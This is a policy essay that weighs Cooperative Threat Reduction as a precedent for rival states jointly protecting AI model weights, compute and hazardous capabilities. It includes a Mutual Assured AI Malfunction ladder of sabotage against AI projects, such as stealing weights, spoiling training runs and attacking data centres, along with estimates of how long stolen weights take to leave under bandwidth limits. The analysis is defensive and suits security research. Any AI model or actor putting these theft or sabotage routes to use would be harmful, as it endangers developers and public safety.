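# Cooperative Threat Reduction as a model for securing dangerous AI among rival states

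## What Cooperative Threat Reduction did, and what the AI comparison claims

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is a United States government programme that began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking apart. The United States paid for and helped carry out work to protect and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that its old rival had built. The programme is also called Nunn-Lugar, after Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, who sponsored the law that created it. The early work centred on Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, the four new states with Soviet strategic nuclear weapons on their soil. The programme later spread to dozens of other countries, but cooperation with Russia largely stopped between 2013 and 2014.

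The programme is relevant to AI because one nuclear power let another into its weapons sites and accepted its help in guarding them. Rival states today, above all the United States and China, have AI systems and hardware that a terrorist group, a criminal gang or another government might steal. If Washington and Moscow could cooperate on warheads, perhaps Washington and Beijing could do the same on AI. The strength of that inference depends a good deal on what the programme did.

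### The danger in 1991

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, and by the end of December the Soviet Union no longer existed. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service survey, reports that the country had more than 11,000 warheads on its long-range weapons: nearly 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, 940 submarine-launched missiles and 162 heavy bombers. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that carries out Cooperative Threat Reduction, puts the whole nuclear arsenal at 30,000 weapons, alongside an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), by the agency's former senior historian, puts the nuclear total at about 27,000.

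In *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, Blanton and Savranskaya (2016) published a declassified CIA list from September 1991 that places 3,429 strategic warheads in Soviet republics outside Russia. On 15 December 1991 Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, said on television that if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their stockpile, as many as 250 weapons could still escape it. Blanton and Savranskaya call this a prediction, though it reads more like arithmetic on an assumed success rate. They add that no warhead leaked and give the programme much of the credit.

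Another concern was fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed to make a nuclear weapon, which a thief can carry off in small amounts. The Soviet system had protected it mainly through secret-police control over the whole society and by isolating the people who worked with it. A US embassy cable of November 1994, in Blanton and Savranskaya's collection, describes how, once that control weakened, individual facilities lacked the protection that was normal at American nuclear sites.

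The weapons workforce was another concern. In July 1993 the Russian atomic energy minister told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two nuclear weapons design centres, had not received their pay for the month. A year later the arrears had reached three months, according to another embassy cable, posted by the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington. In it, diplomats argued that unpaid wages made thefts more likely, though not certain.

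### The law and the umbrella agreement

President George H. W. Bush signed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, or Nunn-Lugar Act, on 12 December 1991. Congress cited in the law a request by Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons. The Act allowed the government to transfer up to $400 million within the existing defence budget to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons; to transport, store, disable and safeguard them before their destruction; and to set up verifiable safeguards against their spread.

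Congress attached conditions to the aid from the start. Before a recipient could get help, the President had to certify that it was committed to spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling weapons. The recipient also had to avoid military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, keep components of destroyed warheads out of new ones, and make it easier for the United States to verify the destruction.

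American law alone could not give American contractors access to a Russian missile base. They also needed the umbrella agreement, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in Washington on 17 June 1992. Russia Matters (2017), a project at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the risks both men took. Bush was giving aid to institutions that had aimed weapons of mass destruction at America and its allies, and Yeltsin was admitting former enemies to Russia's secret cities. The agreement's text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces, commits the two parties to cooperate "in order to assist the Russian Federation". The United States was the donor and Russia the recipient, and the stated aim did not include Russian help in protecting American weapons.

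The agreement settled three practical issues that determine whether foreign technicians can work: who pays if something goes wrong, whether the recipient may tax the aid, and what the donor may inspect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the G8 countries copied these provisions when they set up their own fund for such work in 2002. Recipients had to exempt the aid from taxes, protect donors and their staff from liability, accept monitoring and audits, and give donor representatives adequate access to work sites.

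Narrower agreements on particular weapons followed under the 1992 agreement. One on chemical weapons, which the two governments circulated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, states that the United States would not be responsible for the proper use of the material, training or services it supplied, or for their failure. A later agreement on nuclear material, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), opens by placing all its activities under the 1992 terms. The two sides therefore did not have to renegotiate liability for every project, but a large body of work depended on one document with an expiry date.

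### Four kinds of work

In its early years, CTR spent more than half its funding on destroying delivery systems, which are the missiles, silos, bombers and submarines that carry warheads to their targets. One project was to eliminate Ukraine's SS-24 missiles. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the United States and Ukraine could not at first agree on how to eliminate the missiles' rocket motors, and by 2006 the Pentagon had stopped asking for new money. Work later resumed under a different arrangement, in which Ukraine financed a plant to wash the propellant out of the motors with water. The United States paid to store 160 motors safely and bought the empty casings, which also provided good evidence that the motors had been eliminated.

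The programme did not itself dismantle warheads. In the official figures, a "deactivated" warhead is one whose delivery missile CTR had helped to destroy. The warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus went to Russia.

Cooperative Threat Reduction helped Russia protect nuclear warheads as they moved by rail, where they were easier to attack than in a bunker. The United States supplied armoured blankets and containers for the warheads, safer rail cars, and emergency vehicles in case of an accident. After the attacks of September 2001, Harahan writes, Russian generals asked for help moving hundreds of warheads from operational rocket armies and naval ports to national storage sites. Pentagon figures cited in the Congressional Research Service survey equate 48 trainloads with 1,000 to 1,500 warheads, or roughly 20 to 30 per train.

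Work at storage sites went more slowly. For years Russia would not say exactly how many sites needed work, and it refused American staff the access needed to design the upgrades. Agreements in February 2003 opened some of the sites. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised in 2005 to speed up the work, and the two countries finished the upgrades by the end of 2008. The United States never helped with upgrades at operational sites.

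**Protecting and accounting for fissile material.** Material accounting means measuring the stocks and flows of nuclear material so that a loss appears as a discrepancy in the records. Without it, a guard may not know that anything is missing. At each site, the US Department of Energy first made rapid upgrades, installing hardened doors, locks, fences and barriers to delay intruders. It then made comprehensive upgrades, adding detectors, central alarms and electronic access control and, where possible, consolidating material in fewer places.

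The largest building was a storage facility at Mayak in the Urals, meant to hold the fissile material from the equivalent of 25,000 warheads. The Congressional Research Service lists $387 million for its construction between 1994 and 2001, plus more than 26,000 containers. The facility received its first material in July 2006, twelve years after construction funding began.

**Employing weapons scientists.** In late 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. Its founding text (National Academies, *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center*) gives the aim as preventing the spread of "technologies and expertise", since scientists who emigrate take their knowledge with them. According to the Congressional Research Service,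 the centre funded 2,702 proposals with $836.5 million in grants, about $220 million of it American, and supported more than 70,000 former weapons scientists.

Changes of career are harder to count than missiles, and this part of the effort had the weakest accounts. A parallel Energy Department programme paired Russian scientists with American laboratories and companies. In 1999 government auditors found that US weapons laboratories had spent nearly half of the programme's funds, and that Russian institutes had received only about a third after Russian taxes and fees. In 2007 the auditors reported that the department had overstated the number of weapons scientists it supported by counting people who had never worked on weapons.

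### Project Sapphire

In some places it was sensible to remove the material altogether. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, held more than half a ton of highly enriched uranium left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. The uranium was about 90 per cent enriched, making it usable in a bomb, and US officials believed Iran and Iraq were searching the region for such material.

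Andy Weber, an American diplomat, was the first US official to learn of it. In March 1994 he visited the plant with Elwood Gift, a nuclear engineer, and they took samples, which a laboratory in Tennessee analysed. A team of 31 Americans arrived that autumn. According to the National Security Archive, they worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, repacking the uranium into 448 shipping containers. Air Force transport planes flew it to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, and lorries took it to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

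The amount of uranium removed is usually given as about 600 kilograms, though the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581. According to the same account, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, initiated the project with Russia's full knowledge. Kazakhstan received compensation, largely as equipment, which a Kazakh official later valued at about $30 million. The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire* reports that the Department of Energy diluted the uranium into reactor fuel at Oak Ridge under international safeguards.

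Project Sapphire was the programme's cleanest success, but conditions were unusually favourable. Kazakhstan wanted the material gone, all of it fitted into a few aircraft, and uranium, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied.

### How the help reached its recipients

CTR provided help that recipients asked for. Harahan describes the founding idea as the United States responding to specific requests from the new states, at first with equipment and expertise. American agencies bought the cranes, fences, containers and training, hired the contractors, and sent programme managers to live in the region or visit often. The science centres paid grants to individuals, but most of the help came as goods and services whose use the donor could check.

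The Pentagon did check how its aid was used. Its contracting rules require recipients to let American officials confirm that equipment is in place, working and being used for its intended purpose. Its records also covered small expenses. An October 1996 memorandum, which Blanton and Savranskaya reproduce, justifies spending $5,000 on a ceremony at a Ukrainian missile division where workers were destroying an SS-19 missile and its silo. The expenses included lunch at $15 a head, dinner at $30 and some mementos.

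This kind of access irritated Russian officials from early on. In March 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Yevgeny Primakov, warned Yeltsin that the Americans meant to take a full inventory of Russian nuclear weapons and bring them under US control, though he thought some mutually beneficial agreements were possible. Two decades later Russian officials were still objecting, by then arguing that the inspections were not reciprocal.

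### Official totals

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) shows the program's status on 31 May 2013, about two weeks before the umbrella agreement expired. The first column of figures covers the former Soviet Union and Albania.

| | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
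| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

By the same date the programme had supported 616 train shipments of warheads and upgraded security at 24 storage sites. These figures come from the scorecard's final update, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The warhead count also stopped there, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency still gives 7,616 in an overview that runs to 2017.

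Spending is harder to reduce to one figure because four departments eventually shared the work. The Congressional Research Service puts their combined worldwide spending at about $1.65 billion in the 2013 fiscal year. Its figures for destroying delivery systems in the four states that inherited Soviet nuclear weapons add up to roughly $2.4 billion between 1993 and 2015. The Energy Department's programme for protecting nuclear material received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014.

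These totals measure hardware and money, and are only a rough guide to danger. Arms control treaties required Russia to make many of the missile cuts anyway, and CTR helped it carry them out. The programme has a stronger claim to success in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, the other three states that inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, because the promise of American help was part of what persuaded them to give up those weapons. Whether the programme also prevented thefts is unknown. Nunn and Lugar concede in their foreword to Harahan's history that nobody can determine what tragedies it averted.

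CTR today is mostly a different kind of programme. The Pentagon requested $358.5 million for it in the 2016 fiscal year, including $264.6 million for biological work such as laboratory security and disease surveillance. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports that by 2017 the biological work had reached more than 30 countries in Africa, Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union, and that other teams were strengthening border controls in Jordan and Lebanon. Nuclear work with Kazakhstan has also continued. Around the thirtieth anniversary of Sapphire in 2024, American officials told The Astana Times that the two countries had removed or diluted a further 210 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since Sapphire.

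### What the comparison is about

Three AI assets stand where the warheads, the uranium and the scientists' knowledge stood.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Developers produce the weights by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts them to improve the model's answers. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing to help with an attack. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. The comparison mainly concerns weights that their owners keep secret.

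Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Of the three assets, it is the most familiar to people who have worked on arms control, because chips are manufactured objects that sit in buildings and use a lot of power.

A hazardous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could help cause mass harm, such as carry out advanced cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. No one can physically lock a capability away, because it exists wherever someone has suitable weights and enough compute to run them, and another developer may arrive at it independently.

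The rival states are chiefly the United States and China, and the danger they might share is that a third party could steal a dangerous AI asset. Each also worries about theft by the other. The United States did not face this problem in the same way when it helped secure Russian warheads, because it had no plan to steal them. AI assets also belong largely to private companies, whereas every Soviet warhead belonged to a state.

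The comparison is an argument by analogy rather than an established doctrine, and people can mean two different things by it. In its strong form, rivals would fund and jointly protect each other's AI assets. The United States might pay for secure servers at a Chinese laboratory, with American auditors entitled to see them in use, and Chinese engineers might have similar rights at a data centre in Texas. In its weak form, rivals would share protective methods and warnings, but each would pay for and run its own security. For example, they would tell each other how to guard model weights against a corrupt employee, or that a criminal group was trying to break in.

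CTR resembles the strong form in that the United States paid for fences around Russian warheads, but the strong form is reciprocal and CTR was not. Russia never audited an American missile base under the programme, and it came to resent the imbalance. Two rivals of roughly equal standing would presumably insist on mutual access, so they would be attempting something harder than what Bush and Yeltsin signed. The weak form requires less than CTR delivered. It could begin with a security manual or a telephone call, and neither side would have to admit auditors.

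## Why a state would pay to protect a rival's dangerous assets

Whether rivals share fences and auditors or only a security manual, one of them has to spend money or effort on guarding something that the other could use against it. The argument that this would be worthwhile for AI, as it was for Soviet weapons, has five premises:

1. If a third party stole the rival's asset, the donor would suffer too.
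2. The rival protects the asset less well than it should.
3. The donor has money, equipment or knowledge that would make theft less likely.
4. The help does not strengthen the rival, or expose the donor's own secrets, by more than the added safety is worth.
5. The rival accepts the help.

Russia in the early 1990s roughly met all five conditions, although it accepted the help with misgivings. Blair (1992), a specialist in nuclear command, recalled that as the Soviet Union was breaking up, few observers dismissed the possibility that its command system could lose control of some weapons. A stolen warhead could have ended up in an American port, so the United States had its own reason to want Russia's warheads secured.

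The reasons a state would under-protect its own weapons are less obvious. Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz debated this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz thought new nuclear states would look after their arsenals because they had every incentive to. Sagan replied that armed forces have their own habits and budgets, and leave weaknesses in place even when fixing them would serve the national interest. In the early 1970s, for example, the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages to a missile submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk because it assumed American spies could not reach it. The navy also put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there because of the cable. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, and the Soviet general staff kept using it until a spy told Moscow about the tap.

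Sagan's explanation matters to a donor because money does not correct careless habits. Russian nuclear sites in the 1990s were short of money, so a donor could help by buying them fences. The same kind of help would do little for a rich AI laboratory with careless staff.

Even rich and careful owners also have an economic reason to under-protect their models. A laboratory deciding how much to spend on security will compare the cost with its own potential losses from theft. If criminals used a stolen Chinese model to attack American hospitals, the Chinese laboratory would bear little of the damage, and the same is true in reverse. Each laboratory will therefore tend to buy less security than the two countries together would want. This is probably the best general reason for a donor to pay, since it does not depend on the rival being poor or in chaos.

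### The donor's test

The first four premises fit into one inequality. Helping is worthwhile for the donor if

Δp × L > C + G + E

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of theft due to the help, and L is the donor's loss if a theft happens. Their product is the expected loss the donor avoids. On the other side, C is the cost of the help, G is the rival's gain from it, and E is the damage from any secrets the donor exposes by helping. G includes only gains that hurt the donor, so it excludes benefits such as warmer huts for Russian guards.

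The numbers in this example are imaginary. Suppose the theft of a rival's AI model would cost the donor $200 billion, and the chance of a theft over five years is 4 per cent without help and 2 per cent with equipment and training. Helping then saves the donor an expected 0.02 × $200 billion, or $4 billion. The help costs $0.5 billion, the rival's gain from it does the donor $1 billion of harm, and the exposed secrets do another $0.5 billion. The donor should help, because it spends or loses $2 billion to save $4 billion. The table changes one number at a time.

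| Change (all figures imaginary) | Expected saving | Total cost | Worth helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Yes |
| The help costs three times as much | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | Yes |
| The chance of theft falls by 0.8 percentage points instead of 2 | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion | No |
| The rival's gain does $3.5 billion of harm instead of $1 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.5 billion | No |

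The budget is the factor least likely to change whether the program is worth paying for, although it is what legislators mostly argue about. Two decades of Cooperative Threat Reduction work on protecting nuclear material cost far less than the damage a nuclear explosion in a city would have caused. Russia also gained almost nothing over its rival, since it already had thousands of warheads and better fences did not add to them.

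Where the programme destroyed missiles, it arguably left Russia weaker, which made the spending easier to defend. In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, a paper for the US Army War College, Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996) recalled that supporters sold Nunn-Lugar to Congress as a programme to dismantle a foe's weapons, and expected that it would be harder to find money for the safety and security of an arsenal its owner meant to keep. All help with AI security would face this difficulty, since China would keep its models.

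The fall in probability, Δp, is the least understood term in the inequality. Even twenty years later, nobody could put a figure on it for Cooperative Threat Reduction, as the programme's two sponsors in effect conceded. When the possible loss is very large, an untestable claim of a small fall in probability can justify almost any programme. The inequality can help two people find out what they disagree about, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

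The formula leaves out whether the recipient will accept the help, because the recipient makes its own calculation. Frketic and his co-authors, four American officers on a fellowship at Harvard, expected a hostile state to suspect that the United States wanted information about its nuclear programme, or enough control over its arsenal to stop it from using the weapons. Yevgeny Primakov had given Yeltsin much the same warning in 1992. Acceptance also depends on relations between the two governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-Chinese work on nuclear security, ten years after the two countries opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing.

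Other countries may object as well. Frketic and colleagues give the example of American nuclear assistance to North Korea, which Japan and South Korea might see as a hostile act. A donor with allies near its rival would have to weigh their objections when deciding whether to help.

### Safer weapons and bolder deployment

Much of the thinking about what the rival gains dates from the 1990s, when American scholars expected more countries to build nuclear weapons and wondered whether to help them do so safely. Reliable data were scarce, so Peter Feaver's *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992) offered a general framework for working out how such countries would control their weapons. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) then modelled how the United States should respond to these countries.

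They start from an awkward side effect of trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Denying a country critical materials may not stop it from building a bomb, and if it goes ahead anyway, its arsenal is more likely to be unsafe. The United States can then keep up the pressure and hope the country gives in, attack its weapons programme, or give up on prevention and help make the arsenal safer. In the model, the right choice depends on three things:

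- American preferences, which may be "purist" or "pragmatist" about the spread of nuclear weapons.
- The other country's size, its closeness to the United States and its appetite for risk.
- How far the weapons programme has advanced, from before the first weapon to full deployment.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case and analyse it as a signalling game, in which each side tries to infer from its opponent's actions what kind of opponent it faces. North Korea most prefers an outcome in which no type of US government attacks, while the United States most prefers one in which no type of North Korean government deploys.

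The special case does not apply to China, which is neither small nor at an early stage in AI, but the general choice between preventing a rival's program and helping to secure it still does. In the model, assistance means giving up the original goal of prevention. The United States has not given up that goal in AI, where its export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips. If it also helped to secure Chinese laboratories, it would be protecting models whose development it was trying to slow. An administration could defend both policies, but it would have to explain to Congress why it wanted Chinese AI to be both slower and safer, and to Beijing why its interest in safety was sincere.

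Frketic and his co-authors call the trade-off between safety and readiness the most widely recognised drawback of helping a rival secure its weapons. A state that trusts its safeguards may keep its weapons closer to launch. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how this concern affected policy towards Pakistan. American officials considered sharing permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They decided against it, in part because better control over launch might encourage Pakistan to hold its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk.

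This is evidence of what officials feared, not of what Pakistan would have done with the locks. The fear also makes more sense for some safeguards than for others. A coded lock removes one reason to keep weapons in storage, because it makes handing them to units in the field less dangerous, while a stronger storage building has no such effect. Most of the security work in Russia concerned storage and transport, which may be partly why the risk of bolder deployment was not a major objection to it.

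A donor cannot assume that Δp is positive, because safety measures can create dangers of their own. Sagan describes how the US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could check whether an attack had begun if the radar link went dead. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one of them had gone off, the explosion would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack.

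### Would a secure laboratory race harder?

RAND makes a similar argument about AI. Giving China safety technology, the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI, could also help Chinese organisations move faster and take more risks. China would use more reliable systems more widely in military and other critical work, which could make it a stronger competitor. It could also deploy systems that were somewhat safer but still unreliable in places where a failure might start a crisis.

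RAND considers the reply that withholding techniques gains little because Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of them before long. It accepts some of this but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The reply also addresses only the donor's secrets. It would not reassure someone worried about racing, because China would still move faster once it had developed its own safety techniques.

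RAND is writing about methods that make AI systems more reliable, not about guarding the building where the weights are stored. Laboratory security could still encourage racing for a different reason. If a developer has put off training a dangerous model because it could not keep the weights safe, better security would give it one less reason to wait.

A better reply is that effective security slows people down. Researchers get less done when they work on isolated networks and need a colleague's approval to access the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists balancing security and productivity among the hard problems of protecting AI developers. Unlike a seatbelt, which barely affects the driver, strict security takes time that a donor can't give back, even if it reimburses the expense. The net effect would depend on the laboratory. One that was already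 racing would probably slow down, while one that had stopped for lack of security might start again.

Donors can reduce the risk by choosing what to share. RAND suggests sharing only subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, though it admits that some of these could also encourage bolder use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied when a state can share safety technology without giving away more sensitive knowledge.

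### Theft by terrorists and theft by the rival

CTR guarded Russian warheads against third parties, and the United States, which funded it, was not a likely thief. With AI weights, the rival government may be both the most capable thief and the one with the most to gain. A terrorist group that stole a leading model's weights would still need specialised chips to run it at any scale, and Washington and Beijing already have them.

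Each government therefore probably fears theft by the other at least as much as theft by terrorists. This makes the premise about shared harm harder to apply. A Chinese laboratory would most value protection against American intelligence, and the United States has no wish to strengthen that protection. The donor's lost chance to spy on its rival belongs in G, and for an intelligence agency it could be the largest loss in the calculation.

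The United States and China still face a shared danger from terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and experts from both countries have described it. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue (talks between unofficial experts) on AI and national security. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, four participants discuss whether the two countries could work together against this threat. Kyle Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories build most of the leading models, and argues that both countries have an interest in preventing attacks on their infrastructure and public safety. Qi Haotian agrees, and says that preventing such harm is not a concession to a rival. Zheng Lefeng writes that the two countries' perceptions of the threat overlap heavily.

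These views come from a group that meets to find common ground, and they do not bind either government. Zheng also cites differing threat perceptions as one reason the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing of substance. Perhaps the governments were focused on the threat they pose to each other rather than the terrorist threat on which the experts agree.

The essays also concern the misuse of publicly available models rather than the theft of secret weights. Chan notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to some of the most capable systems available. If a terrorist can rent or download a dangerous model, guarding the weights of a similar one prevents little harm. In the donor's test, L should therefore include only what a thief gains beyond what is openly available. That may still be a lot, because a thief can run an altered copy without a company monitoring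 its use, and a laboratory's unreleased models may be more dangerous than anything it sells.

Rivalry between the two countries could cause a further loss. In one of Chan's examples, a criminal or terrorist group attacks one of them and makes the attack look as if it came from elsewhere. Chan proposes an emergency channel so that the two governments could establish the source before the crisis escalated. Frketic and his co-authors similarly feared that a neighbouring nuclear state might mistake a nuclear accident for an attack. If a gang used a stolen Chinese model against American power stations, Washington might well blame Beijing. China would then have a strong interest in the United States knowing who had the weights, and the United States would have an interest in China not losing them.

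Chan also proposes that the two countries set common limits on what models will help with, so that attackers cannot turn to the more permissive country, and that they exchange information about people who try to misuse models. The Brookings piece thus supports sharing warnings and standards, but none of its four contributors proposes that either country pay for the other's security or send engineers into its laboratories.

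### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists would object to such help even if it cost nothing and gave away no secrets, because they think each power's AI projects should stay vulnerable to the other. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

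The argument begins with a state that races to build AI far more capable than anyone else's. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way the rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and since each state can expect this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of possible actions:

- **Espionage:** spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
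- **Covert sabotage:** stealing model weights, secretly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
- **Overt sabotage:** open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- **Physical attack:** strikes on the same targets.
- **Broader hostilities:** large-scale attacks on data centres, or threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think sabotage is relatively easy and defence very hard. Burying a large data centre to protect it from missiles could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They also want states to agree not to build such defences. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in order to stay vulnerable to each other.

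The same paper also calls for keeping weights away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. This creates a conflict because the same security measures would also hinder rival states. Stricter staff vetting might keep out a terrorist's recruit, but it would also make it harder for a rival government to place or blackmail an insider, which is one of the ways Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to happen. They write that an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. Fixing that flaw would close the route to both criminals and foreign intelligence services.

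The United States could help Russia protect its warheads from terrorists without weakening its own deterrent, because the fences that keep out thieves don't stop missiles. Guarding a warhead could even make it easier to attack. According to Sagan, the Soviet military put triple security fences around its missile silos, which protected the warheads from theft and sabotage but also helped American analysts find the silos in photographs. With AI, a thief and a rival government may get in through the same software flaw, so a state that helps its rival fix the flaw could also lose its own way in.

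Protection could perhaps guard against theft without preventing sabotage. Model weights are a very large file, so a strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre would make copying them out slow and conspicuous. The cooling system and power supply would be as exposed to sabotage as before. Rivals would lose weight theft as an option, but the deterrent does not depend on it. Of the possible measures, this kind looks the most compatible with both preventing theft and preserving deterrence.

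A donor could also provide enough security to stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence service. That gap in ability exists today, but it may not last. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to let less skilled people carry out operations like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and that only states or highly skilled operatives could have produced. The plan would also require a Chinese laboratory to install a security system from a donor that wanted to remain able to break in, and the laboratory would be foolish to do so.

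If the help worked against every intruder, only the violent forms of sabotage would remain possible. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks on AI projects partly so that they don't have to bomb those projects. A government that had helped make its rival's laboratories very hard to hack, and then became alarmed by what they were building, would have fewer options short of a missile strike. For a donor that relies on the threat of sabotage, losing those options adds a lot to G and could outweigh the whole benefit of preventing theft. A donor that thinks the threat of sabotage is likely to start a war would consider the loss a benefit, at least if its rival also gave up the threat.

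## Weights and capabilities: assets that can be copied, rediscovered and not recalled

The donor's test rests on the assumption that guarding an asset contains the danger. This is largely true for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Making either requires reactors or enrichment plants, which no terrorist group is known to have built. A group that wants a bomb has to steal the material or find a government willing to hand it over, so a state that guards its stocks well closes one of the few routes. The owner can also weigh the material, and a theft of ten kilograms leaves the stock ten kilograms short.

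Material accounting turns the missing weight into a sum. The Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry based on international safeguards rules, gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of a period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock staff measure at the end. MUF is the material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 110. It should then hold 410 kilograms, but staff measure 407, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

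Whether a loss of 3 kilograms is alarming depends on how much material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The imaginary plant has lost less than half of one significant quantity, whereas the uranium removed from Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire amounted to more than twenty.

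The method has limits even for metal. Where inspectors count sealed items, the Department of Energy expects no discrepancy and investigates any it finds. Plants that process material in bulk expect a small discrepancy, because measurements are imprecise. If the imaginary plant can measure its stock to within 2 kilograms, its staff should look for the missing 3. A plant with twenty times the material and the same proportional error could be out by 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities, without any theft. A common estimate puts the unaccounted-for material in the American weapons programme at nearly six tons. Accounting is coarse, but it can reveal a large theft because the missing material has to leave a gap.

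### Copying and deletion

If a laboratory has three copies of a model's weights in January, makes and deletes none, and finds three in December, the equation gives zero. It would still give zero if a thief had made a fourth copy in June. The owner loses only secrecy, so counting the copies can't reveal the theft. Records of who has read the file can reveal it, but only if they are complete and the thief hasn't altered them.

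The thief also avoids most of the expense of training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). It also reports that one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly at least once and arguably twice, citing a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

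A leak is irreversible because nobody can show that every copy has been deleted. Suppose an American company's weights turn up on a server in Shanghai and Beijing agrees to delete them. Inspectors could watch workers shred the drives, but they couldn't tell whether drives elsewhere held other copies. With stolen uranium, they could compare the amount returned with the amount missing, but a file can be copied any number of times, so there is no total to check against. A promise to delete would therefore rest on trust, or on monitoring the chips that any surviving copy would need to run, which inspectors can at least count.

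Removing dangerous material was one of the programme's best tools, but it would not work for weights because they can be copied. Project Sapphire ended a danger in about six weeks by moving the uranium to Tennessee. If a Chinese laboratory sent its weights there, that would only create another copy.

### Limiting outgoing data

Preventing theft is more promising than trying to recover stolen weights. RAND estimates that the leading models take up terabytes, and the time a thief needs to copy one depends on how fast data can leave the building.

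A model with one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits if each parameter is stored in one byte. Dividing that size by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the minimum time needed to send out a complete copy.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one full copy to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | about 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | about 2 hours |
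| 100 megabits per second | about 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | about 9 days |
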